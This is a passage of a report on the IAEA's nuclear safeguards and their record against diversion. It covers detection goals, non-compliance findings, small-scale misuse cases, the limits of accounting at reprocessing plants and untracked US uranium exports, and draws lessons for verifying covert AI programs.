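# Safeguards on supplied nuclear material: their record against diversion and what it predicts for covert AI programs

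## Nuclear supply, safeguards and what counts as diversion

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that check whether nuclear items stay in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies most of them. It began work in 1957, after US President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Its statute gives it the somewhat conflicting jobs of spreading the civil uses of nuclear energy and making sure that its help does not further any military purpose.

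Exporting governments faced the same tension. From the 1950s they supplied other states with reactors, reactor fuel and heavy water (a rare form of water that some reactors need). In return they asked recipients to promise peaceful use and, increasingly, to accept inspection. Whether a recipient kept its word depends a good deal on what it promised, who checked, and which events count as diversion.

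### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split when hit by neutrons of any speed. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (The numbers identify isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights.) Neither isotope can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. So a state that wants a bomb has to make its fissile material in large, expensive plants or get it from a state that already has some.

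The IAEA's inspection system relies on watching nuclear material because its planners assume that a state has already prepared everything else it needs for a weapon. The current edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into the metal parts of a weapon if it had already built the workshops, tried out the processes, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. Starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, the estimate is seven to ten days. This is a cautious planning assumption, not evidence that the rest of a bomb is easy to make.

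One way to make the material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two uranium isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight, so separating them takes a lot of machinery. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to a few per cent. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90%. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make HEU, which is a problem for exporters.

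The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, whatever its owner intends. That plutonium sits inside spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. To use it, a state needs a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium and uranium from the fission products.

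The hydrogen in heavy water is almost entirely deuterium, the heavier isotope, which makes up only about 150 parts per million of the hydrogen in ordinary water. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. A state with uranium ore, heavy water and a reprocessing plant can therefore obtain plutonium without an enrichment plant. But heavy water is not itself nuclear material, so the standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers uranium, plutonium and thorium, does not cover it. It is inspected only where a narrower agreement lists it by name.

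### Four levels of check

The weakest arrangement is a peaceful-use pledge without inspection. Supplier and buyer typically sign a cooperation agreement, in which the buyer may promise to keep the goods out of weapons and may also agree to inspection. Without an inspection clause, the supplier has only the buyer's word and whatever its own diplomats and spies can find out. In the first assistance projects, suppliers commonly sent their own inspectors, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Suppliers later handed nearly all inspection to the IAEA.

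Item-specific safeguards cover only the reactors, materials or equipment listed in an agreement. A state can lawfully run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected one of its own. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have agreements of this kind. Older agreements prohibited any use that would further a military purpose. Since 1975, agreements have also explicitly prohibited use in nuclear explosives, a change made a year after India set off a nuclear device for what it called peaceful purposes.

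A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to have one. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* puts the number of such agreements at 175 in early 2020, with fewer than ten treaty members still lacking one. In practice, for the first two decades, inspectors concentrated on the material and plants that governments had declared. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors has since insisted that inspectors check whether declarations are complete as well as correct.

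Safeguards are also weaker for states with very little nuclear material, which can sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedures. Under the original 1974 text, these states did not have to report their existing material or let inspectors in. The Board acknowledged this weakness in 2005 and rewrote the text.

The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, is the strongest level of safeguards. States join voluntarily, but must then report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and exports of items such as heavy water, and must open more places to inspectors. When a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so for a state in 1999.

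According to Heinonen's report, none of the eight states whose breaches came before the Board had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it appears, because the findings on Iraq, Romania and North Korea date from 1991 to 1993, before the protocol existed. Joining is also voluntary, so a government with something to hide can stay out, and the members' record would look clean even if the extra inspections caught nobody.

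Once inspection starts, each higher level of safeguards mostly adds coverage. An item-specific agreement need not be any laxer than a comprehensive one for the items it lists. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA described essentially the same technical goal for detecting diversion under both. Item-specific safeguards give a supplier most of what it needs if it is worried only about its own reactor, but not if it is worried about whether the buyer will end up with a bomb.

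### What an inspector does at a reactor

Safeguards start before a plant has any fuel. The government sends the IAEA the plant's design, which under a 1992 rule it should do as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then visit to see whether the building matches the design, and they can check again later.

Once the reactor runs, inspectors mainly take stock of its fuel. The fuel arrives in sealed assemblies and stays in them, so inspectors can track each assembly individually. They compare the operator's records with the reports the government has sent to the IAEA. They also count and identify the assemblies, measure the radiation of some to confirm that they are fuel, and look for signs that any have been opened. Seals and cameras monitor the fuel between visits. Some reactors refuel while running, so there is no refueling shutdown in which to count the fuel. At these, the IAEA installs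 detectors near the core and along the route to the storage pond to register each bundle as it comes out.

These checks would not reveal an operator who kept every declared assembly in place and irradiated undeclared uranium in the same core. At research reactors, the IAEA can install an instrument that determines the reactor's true power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. Inspectors can use the power record to judge whether the operator could have made a substantial amount of unreported plutonium. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, which laboratories examine for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that should not be there.

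If the accounting records and the inspector's findings disagree, the government gets a chance to explain. A gap as large as one bomb's worth of material counts as a possible anomaly and is reported to the IAEA's Director General. According to the 2001 glossary, inspectors planned their measurements of declared stocks to have a 90% chance of detection where they wanted high assurance and 20% where they accepted low assurance. The US Department of Energy counted only about 270 inspectors, with a 2020 budget of about 148 million euros for verification worldwide.

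Reactors are easier to safeguard than reprocessing and enrichment plants because their fuel comes in pieces that inspectors can count. The plants handle liquids, powders and gases, and every measurement of these has some error, so the measured amount never exactly matches the amount on the books. Inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for. At large plants, this figure can be so uncertain that it reveals little about whether a small amount is missing.

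### Significant quantities and detection goals

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The closer the material is to weapon form, the less time inspectors allow themselves to detect a loss. In the table, the quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's current glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition. The US Department of Energy gave the same goals in a 2021 booklet.

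| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it to weapon metal | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide and similar compounds | 1 month |
| Unirradiated HEU | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide and similar compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
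| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The figure for low-enriched and natural uranium is three times the figure for HEU, presumably because enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste.

As the top two rows show, a state that had everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in about a week, while the inspectors' goal is to detect a diversion within a month. They might therefore detect it only after the parts were made. For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the materials most supplied reactors hold, the goal roughly matches the conversion time. The IAEA may also accept longer intervals for states about which it has drawn its broader conclusion. All of these are planning targets and do not show how quickly inspectors have detected anything in practice.

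### Two meanings of diversion

In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA described diversion, for states with comprehensive agreements, as "the undeclared removal of declared nuclear material from a safeguarded facility". This is the narrow sense, and the one most people have in mind. The same entry also covered the use of a safeguarded facility to make or process undeclared material.

John Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the narrow reading is mistaken. He defines diversion as the use of nuclear material subject to a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that the material moved and, more importantly, it doesn't matter whether the state ever declared it. His main argument is that if diversion covered only declared material, a government could escape the ban by leaving material off its declaration. He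 also cites the standard agreement, which refers to material "required to be safeguarded", a wider class than the material inspectors actually see. Finally, he cites the IAEA's first definition, from 1961, which described diversion as a recipient state's use of agency-supplied materials, facilities or equipment to further a military purpose or otherwise break the agreement.

In October 2022, four months after Carlson's paper, the IAEA published its current glossary, which defines diversion under a comprehensive agreement as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The definition covers all material that a state should have put under safeguards, so the official definition is now close to Carlson's.

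The phrase about unknown purposes lowers the burden of proof. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon, so the Board can act on a reasonable judgement that diversion is more likely than not. It can also find a state in breach without settling whether diversion happened. Carlson argues that it can do so if a government shuts inspectors out and the IAEA cannot verify that nothing is missing. A list of proven diversions will therefore leave out some cases in which nobody could tell whether material was diverted.

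Military use does not always count as diversion. A state with a comprehensive agreement may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a naval reactor if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Under an item-specific agreement, the same use would be diversion because those agreements prohibit all military use.

The number of diversion cases depends on the definition. If a government secretly enriches unreported uranium for a bomb, that is diversion in Carlson's sense but not in the narrow sense, because nothing left an inspected site. People looking at the same countries may therefore say either that diversion is extremely rare or that several treaty members have diverted material.

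### Diversion and its neighbours

It helps to use "diversion" only in its narrow sense when counting what happened to inspected supplies, and to give the other events their own names. Misuse of a declared facility means that a state uses an inspected plant for unreported work. The 2001 glossary counted this as diversion for treaty members, but the current one lists it separately. Undeclared activity is nuclear work that a state hides from inspectors, usually at a site they do not know about. In a breakout, a state openly ends or defies safeguards and uses declared material for weapons. Theft is committed by a person or group acting against the state or without its knowledge, and preventing it is the job of guards, fences and national police rather than IAEA inspection.

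In a hypothetical case, a country imports a research reactor with its fuel and accepts inspection of both. Some years later, it has 8 kg of plutonium that no inspector is monitoring. Whether this counts as diversion depends on where the plutonium came from.

- If it came out of spent fuel that the operators removed while their records still showed it in the pond, this is diversion.
- If all the declared fuel is in its place, and the operators irradiated extra uranium in the imported reactor without reporting it, this is misuse.
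- If the imported reactor did nothing but its declared work, and the plutonium came from a second reactor that the government never mentioned, this is undeclared activity.
- If the government announced that it was leaving the agreement, sent the inspectors home and then reprocessed the declared fuel, this is breakout.
- If a smuggling ring took it from a store and the government is as alarmed as anyone, this is theft.

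Safeguards on the supplied reactor are meant to warn of secret abuse of that reactor, so they have failed only in the first two cases, and then only if the inspectors noticed nothing. In the case of the second reactor, inspectors applying item-specific safeguards would have done their work perfectly and the country would still have its plutonium. Real schemes can also mix the categories. The IAEA's own example of a path to a bomb starts with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continues with unreported reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends at a site that inspectors don't know about.

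### Why anyone compares this with AI, and two claims to test

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A covert AI program is AI development that a state hides from other states, in breach of an agreement or despite export controls. There is no long record of inspecting such programs, so the nuclear record is the obvious substitute. In both fields a few producers make a scarce physical input that other states find hard to make themselves, the input crosses borders in countable units, and the exporting government attaches conditions, as the United States does with its chip export rules. The comparison is weaker for misuse, because nuclear material has to leave peaceful use to become a bomb, and very often has to leave the building, whereas a chip can train a permitted model one week and a prohibited one the next without moving.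 Counting chips therefore shows less about whether a state is complying, and misuse is a bigger part of the worry.

People who draw on the nuclear record usually rely on two claims. One is that recipients almost never diverted safeguarded supplies, with very few known cases. The other is that states that wanted a bomb used uninspected reactors and plants, some home-built and others supplied on only a promise of peaceful use.

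Both claims can be true without safeguards deserving the credit. Inspection may have made supplied reactors too risky to use for a bomb and pushed governments towards slower and more expensive routes. Or most governments that accepted inspection may never have wanted a bomb. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) lean somewhat towards the second view, writing that peaceful use depends mainly on the commitment of states and that the IAEA only verifies it. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but concedes that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

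One claim could also fail without the other. Secret removals that inspectors missed would undermine the good record on safeguarded supplies, and only later disclosures would reveal them. The claim about other routes would need qualifying if inspected supplies had helped weapons programs without being diverted, for instance by training the engineers who later built uninspected plants.

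## How often safeguarded material has been diverted, and what could have been missed

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025. Its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to *The Atomic Agency Reveals the World's Nuclear Accounts*, a summary on the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. In 2024, the IAEA counted just over 1,300 such places, and Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, said the amount of material under safeguards was still growing.

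The agency also counts the material in significant quantities, each roughly enough for one bomb. The total passed 200,000 in the late 2010s. Known misuse is a minute fraction of that, but the comparison makes safeguards look more effective than the evidence warrants. Most of the total is plutonium in the spent fuel of power reactors, which a government can't use in a bomb without a reprocessing plant. It would be fairer to compare misuse with the inspected material held by states that wanted a bomb, but nobody has a reliable list of those states.

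### What the IAEA concluded for 2025

The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year, and how much it can conclude depends on the agreement the state has signed. *Publication of the IAEA's "Safeguards Statement for 2025"* (2026), from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, gives the latest results.

| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
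| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities; the search for undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only (Iran) | 1 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities at sites that the military attacks of June 2025 had not affected; no conclusion for some of the others |
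| Comprehensive agreement with the old protocol for small quantities | 11 | None |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty | 5 | Inspected material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Item-specific safeguards (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Inspected items stayed in peaceful activities |

Another three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA did no inspection work in North Korea. The agency drew no conclusion about any of these four states.

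The agency vouched for all of a state's nuclear material in 75 of 190 cases. For most of the others, it vouched only for what the government had declared. Inspectors reported "no indication" of diversion, which describes only the evidence they had. Sometimes that evidence is limited for reasons unrelated to cheating. In its statement to the IAEA Board of Governors (2026), the European Union regretted that Ukraine had again not received the broader conclusion because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material. The IAEA still drew the ordinary conclusion for Ukraine and saw no sign of a proliferation problem there.

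### The findings of non-compliance

The IAEA's Board of Governors has reported six states to the UN Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements. Carlson lists them with the years of the findings:

- Iraq (1991). After the Gulf War, inspectors working under a Security Council resolution uncovered several secret enrichment projects.
- Romania (1992). The government that followed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu told the IAEA that his scientists had secretly separated plutonium.
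- North Korea (1993). Samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated, and it refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have settled the matter.
- Libya (2004). Muammar Gaddafi's government had announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret weapons program built on imported centrifuges.
- Iran (2006). It had hidden work on enrichment and plutonium for about 18 years. The Board voted in September 2005 that this amounted to non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council the following February.
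- Syria (2011). The Board concluded that a building at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

A seventh finding came in June 2025, again against Iran. For more than five years, the IAEA had asked Iran to explain uranium at three undeclared places and had received no technically credible answer, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in a statement (2025) that his inspectors could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. In September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the Board had taken the necessary step to report Iran to the Security Council, according to *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Dünya.

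None of the seven findings mainly concerned declared fuel missing from an inspected site. Iraq probably came closest. In 1990 it planned to use fuel from its inspected research reactors for weapons, but the war cut the plan short. North Korea did use its declared spent fuel for weapons, but only after it had expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The other cases mostly involved enrichment, reprocessing or a reactor that the government had not declared.

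There have also been more breaches than findings of non-compliance. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–8 had both failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and the Board treated both cases as very serious without finding non-compliance. In Carlson's account, inspectors presume that a failure to declare may be part of a plan to divert, and the state has to satisfy them that it was not. They look at the quality and quantity of the material, whether the work would fit a plausible route to a bomb for that state, and any research with a weapons use. He considers a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant so serious that the Board will take diversion as the most likely explanation. He attributes the South Korean and Egyptian failures to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstanding, and adds that IAEA staff have settled other, lesser cases of undeclared material without taking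 them to the Board.

South Korea's experiments produced several times more plutonium than Romania's, so the amount of material did not decide these outcomes. The politics probably mattered. Romania's new government wanted to expose its predecessor and requested the inspection itself, while the South Korean government that had to answer for the experiments was cooperative and a close ally of the United States. A count of cheating based on the Board's findings therefore also reflects diplomats' decisions about which cases to include.

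### Supplied items misused on a small scale

The table lists the main cases in which a government, or scientists working for it, made unreported use of a supplied reactor or supplied uranium. These cases are a better test of the claim that recipients almost never diverted inspected supplies. The amounts for Iran, South Korea and Egypt come from the IAEA's reports to its Board between 2003 and 2005. The table leaves out India's CIRUS reactor, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion, because Canada supplied it on a promise of peaceful use, without inspection.

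| Case | Supplied item and supplier | Amount | Share of one significant quantity | Purpose | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1985 | Research reactor, United States | About 0.1 g of plutonium | About 1/80,000 | Unclear; many suspect weapons research | The new government told the IAEA in 1992 |
| South Korea, 1982 | Research reactor, United States | About 0.7 g of plutonium | About 1/11,000 | Research, according to South Korea | Wipe samples from 1997, then an admission in 2004 |
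| South Korea, 2000 | None of importance; the laser equipment was South Korea's own | About 0.2 g of uranium enriched to 10% on average | Less than a millionth | Scientists' own experiment, according to South Korea | South Korea's first declaration under the Additional Protocol, 2004 |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | Heavy-water research reactor, Canada | No agreed amount | Unknown | Weapons program | US intelligence and a defector |
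| Egypt, 1980s–2003 | Research reactors, Soviet Union and Argentina; imported uranium compounds | About 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal and small irradiated samples | Under 1% | Isotope production and research, according to Egypt | IAEA analysts read Egyptian scientists' published papers |
| Iran, 1991 | Natural uranium, China | About 1.8 tonnes | Under a fifth | Tests of enrichment and uranium conversion | Inspectors' questions in 2003, after an exile group had exposed two secret plants |

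A few similar episodes surfaced while inspectors were investigating something bigger. Iraqi chemists separated about 5 g of plutonium before 1991 with the help of a Soviet-supplied reactor. Libyan scientists irradiated small uranium samples in another Soviet-supplied reactor between 1984 and 1990 and extracted a trace of plutonium from some of them. Iran did the same in the research reactor that the United States had supplied before the 1979 revolution, and extracted about 0.1 g. The plutonium from these episodes and those in Romania and South Korea totals roughly 6 g, less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

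Iran's Chinese uranium needs separate treatment because it is by far the largest known amount in the table, and because Iran never entered it in its accounts, though it should have reported the shipment on arrival. China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so the treaty did not require it to ensure that the IAEA was monitoring the uranium in Iran. The uranium was natural, so Iran would have needed a working enrichment plant or a reactor to make weapons material from it. Iran used it to learn, testing centrifuges with some of the gas and turning nearly all of another batch into metal.

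Very little of this is diversion in the narrow sense, the undeclared removal of declared material from an inspected facility. The plutonium experiments were mostly misuse of a declared reactor with undeclared uranium, and Egypt's case was mainly a failure to report. A small Iranian episode comes closer. Iran imported some depleted uranium in 1977, told the IAEA in 1998 that it had lost part of it in processing, and admitted in 2003 that it had used that part in conversion experiments. Depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, has little direct use in a bomb. Even so, the government had given a false explanation for missing material, and inspectors had not caught it at the time.

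Taiwan is the case with the highest stakes and the least certain facts. Canada sold it a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor similar to India's CIRUS, and the reactor started up in 1973 under IAEA safeguards. A reactor of that size can make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The institute that ran it also built laboratories for handling irradiated fuel. In August 1976 *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence believed Taiwan was secretly reprocessing. Taiwan denied it and then, under American pressure, promised to give up reprocessing. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA, defected to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down and took back much of its spent fuel. Chang has since described the weapons program publicly. It is therefore well established that Taiwan pursued a bomb around a supplied,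 inspected reactor, but only suspected that it took fuel from the reactor's inspected stock.

Even small amounts carry some risk, because a chemist who has separated half a gram of plutonium has learned most of the chemistry for separating more. But a program that stays at this scale builds skills without producing a bomb. The cases support the claim that inspected supplies have not been the source of anyone's weapons material, though they weaken the stronger claim that recipients kept to their agreements.

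### How the cases came to light

Inspectors discovered hardly any of these cases by counting the declared stock and finding it short. They learned of them from a new government, a defector, an exile group and scientific papers, and in Iraq from inspections that followed a war. South Korea's plutonium experiment is the main exception, because wipe samples from the declared site contained suspicious particles seven years before the government admitted the experiment.

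The IAEA designed its accounting to detect a missing 8 kg, so gram-scale experiments would never have shown up in the accounts. The absence of shortfalls is therefore good evidence against bomb-sized removals from countable stocks, but almost no evidence against laboratory work.

Romania's experiment stayed secret for about 7 years, Iran's import for 12 and South Korea's plutonium for 22. If these delays are typical, the clean record of the past ten or fifteen years is provisional, and any violations from that time might not surface until the 2030s. Inspectors now have wipe sampling, satellite images and, in the 138 states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the extra access the Protocol gives. These should shorten the delays, but there are too few known cases to measure by how much.

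Large amounts of nuclear material can go unseen, as happened in Syria. In September 2026 the IAEA reported 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a newly declared site in Deir el-Zour, the province where the bombed reactor stood (*IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour*, Associated Press story in Arab News, 2026). The agency attributed the uranium and the reactor to the government of Bashar al-Assad, which fell in December 2024. Syrian officials denied any military intent and said that all the country's nuclear material was now under safeguards. At about 10 tonnes of natural uranium per significant quantity, the metal amounts to roughly seven significant quantities, far more than all the other undeclared items above combined.

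Israel bombed the reactor in 2007, and the Board made its finding in 2011. Inspectors did not see the uranium for about another 13 years, until inspections that Arab News dates to August 2024. Dünya reports that Grossi said Syria's outstanding safeguards questions were resolved and credited Syrian cooperation. None of this was diversion of inspected supplies, and Syria's declared items could all have been in order throughout. A government that will not cooperate can keep tonnes of material hidden even when the IAEA already suspects it.

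### Counting fuel and measuring liquids

At a reactor, an inspector can settle most questions by counting fuel assemblies. If the records list 400 and the inspector finds 399, the gap can't be explained statistically, however large the reactor is.

At a reprocessing plant, workers chop up the assemblies and dissolve them in acid. From then on the plutonium is in tanks and pipes, then in powder, with some in waste and some stuck to the equipment. The operator has to work out how much there is from volumes, weights and chemical samples. At the end of an accounting period, the operator adds what was there at the start to what came in, and subtracts what went out and what is left:

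Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Since the result is never exactly zero, inspectors have to decide whether a given gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gave 1% as the expected measurement accuracy for plutonium at reprocessing plants. With an error of that size, the yearly balance for a plant handling 8,000 kg would have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no plutonium were diverted, measurement error alone would produce a gap of more than 80 kg, in one direction or the other, in about one year in three.

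If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years when nothing is diverted, the alarm goes off when the books come up short by about 1.64 standard errors, or 132 kg. If 8 kg is missing, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%, so the yearly balance can barely detect the loss. If 80 kg is missing, the chance is about 26%. For inspectors to be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss would have to be around 3.3 standard errors, which is about 263 kg or 33 bombs' worth. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a calculation of this kind in a 1990 paper, and it has been the standard objection to safeguards on large plutonium plants ever since.

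The example is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the 1% error as a bias in the same direction all year, as from a miscalibrated tank. If the errors were random and independent from month to month, they would partly cancel, and the yearly standard error would be about 23 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the true figure lies somewhere in between.

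Large gaps do occur at real plants, and the explanations have usually been dull:

- Japan's government acknowledged in January 2003 that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than the calculations predicted. That is about 3% of the total and some 25 significant quantities. A few months later it revised the unexplained part down to 59 kg, after allowing for plutonium in waste, for radioactive decay and for errors in the predictions.
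- At Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed concrete cell for months before operators noticed in April 2005. No one had stolen anything, and the plutonium never left the building.
- In 2009 French officials disclosed that workers dismantling a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache had recovered about 22 kg from its equipment, where the operator had expected about 8 kg. Here the books had been wrong in the other direction.
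- The United States, accounting for its own weapons plutonium in 1996, reported a cumulative gap of 2.8 tonnes between its books and its measured stocks. That equals 350 significant quantities, in a country whose government had no inspectors to deceive.

Such cases show that most missing material is probably in pipes, filters and waste drums, or was never there. They also show that a real diversion could go undetected among ordinary errors. At Sellafield, a loss as large as 160 kg went unnoticed for most of a year.

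### The IAEA's answer for large plants

At such plants, the IAEA supplements the yearly balance with other checks. Plutonium at a reprocessing plant is behind thick concrete and can leave through only a few openings. Inspectors put cameras, seals and radiation detectors on those openings, and they check the building against its design during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go. They also monitor the levels and densities in the tanks continuously, so that they can detect an unexplained transfer as it happens. At Rokkasho, the agency and the Japanese authorities set up an on-site laboratory to analyze samples without first sending them to Austria, and planned for inspectors to be present around the clock whenever the plant runs.

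The main statistical improvement is near-real-time accounting, which closes the balance every few days or weeks instead of once a year. The example plant handles about 670 kg in a month, and a 1% error on that is less than 7 kg, so the loss that inspectors could detect with 95% confidence falls from 263 kg to about 22 kg. By this calculation, a balance every ten days would lower it to around 7 kg, just below one significant quantity. But the calculation ignores the error in measuring what is inside the equipment at the moment of the balance, which becomes the largest source of error as the interval shrinks.

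Frequent balances are also much better at detecting a sudden loss than a slow one. If an instrument reads slightly wrong in the same direction every time, its errors add up over many short periods instead of canceling, leaving inspectors with nearly as much uncertainty as a yearly balance would. Statistical tests for a small, persistent trend across balances help, but they can't correct for a bias that nobody has identified.

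The main dispute is whether cameras and seals make up for the error in measuring the stock. The IAEA argues that several independent barriers together give good assurance, because someone would have to defeat the accounting, the surveillance at the exits and the tank monitoring at the same time, in a building full of inspectors. Critics such as Miller reply that surveillance cannot measure how much is missing. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors have to measure the stock again, with the same error as before. Both points seem right to me, though limited.

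The critics' arithmetic is right, but a government planning to remove material would probably worry more about the cameras than about the material accounts.

In practice the IAEA weighs everything it knows about a state. The Japanese regulator's staff note that Japan has received the broader conclusion for every year since 2003, the year Tokai's 206 kg became public. The agency plainly did not think Japan had taken the plutonium. It based that judgement on all of Japan's nuclear activities, because no material balance at Tokai could have proved it to within one bomb's worth.

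This weakness affects few places. Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has built a full-size commercial reprocessing plant. Enrichment plants in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil also handle material in bulk, but the IAEA expected measurements there to be about five times more accurate than at a reprocessing plant, and their normal product is low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for a weapon. Most states that received foreign reactors never had either kind of plant. Inspectors in those states could count items instead of measuring bulk material, so the good record deserves more trust there than at the few large plants.

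### American uranium that officials could not locate

Exporters could in principle provide a separate check on the IAEA by tracking what they sold. But the United States, the largest supplier of HEU for research reactors, could not do this for a long time.

In 1992 Congress ordered a report on the highly enriched uranium that the United States had sent abroad. Federal agencies estimated the exports at about 17,500 kg, and in 1993 they could verify the location of 1,160 kg, less than 7%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published these figures in a 2011 report on American nuclear material overseas and returned to the problem in 2015. The unverified 16,300 kg or so would amount to several hundred significant quantities, depending on its enrichment.

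The GAO attributed this mainly to the agreements themselves. American cooperation agreements require partners to use the material peacefully, protect it and ask permission before reprocessing it or passing it on, but generally do not require regular reports of what partners hold and where. The Department of Energy's database recorded shipments leaving the United States quite well, but tracked the material much less well after that.

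"Not verified" here means that American officials had no current document or visit to confirm where a given batch was, not that anyone had looked in the right place and found it gone. The material could have gone unverified for several ordinary reasons. Reactors had burned a good part of the uranium-235, operators had sent some of the spent fuel for reprocessing or back to the United States, and companies had moved fuel between European countries that share one inspectorate, Euratom. Most of the HEU had gone to allies such as West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, where Euratom, the IAEA or both kept their own accounts. Those inspectors check a state's whole stock, and Washington cannot learn from their reports which kilograms came from America.

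Given these figures, if a recipient had quietly removed some American HEU in the 1970s, US records would probably not have revealed it. The claim that recipients almost never diverted supplies therefore rests almost entirely on evidence from international inspectors and intelligence. That evidence is weakest for the early decades, because many shipments went out before IAEA inspection was routine.

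The GAO also looked at theft. American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 to foreign sites holding US material and found that the sites met international security guidelines only about half the time. An accountant who later finds material missing might not be able to tell whether it was stolen or the government diverted it in breach of its commitments.

### NUMEC, a disputed loss inside the United States

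The best-known allegation of missing bomb material concerns an American company and involved no export license or IAEA inspection. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that turned government-owned HEU into fuel, including fuel for the US Navy. When the US Atomic Energy Commission took inventory there in 1965, it could not account for somewhat more than 90 kg of HEU, or three or four significant quantities, even after allowing for known losses.

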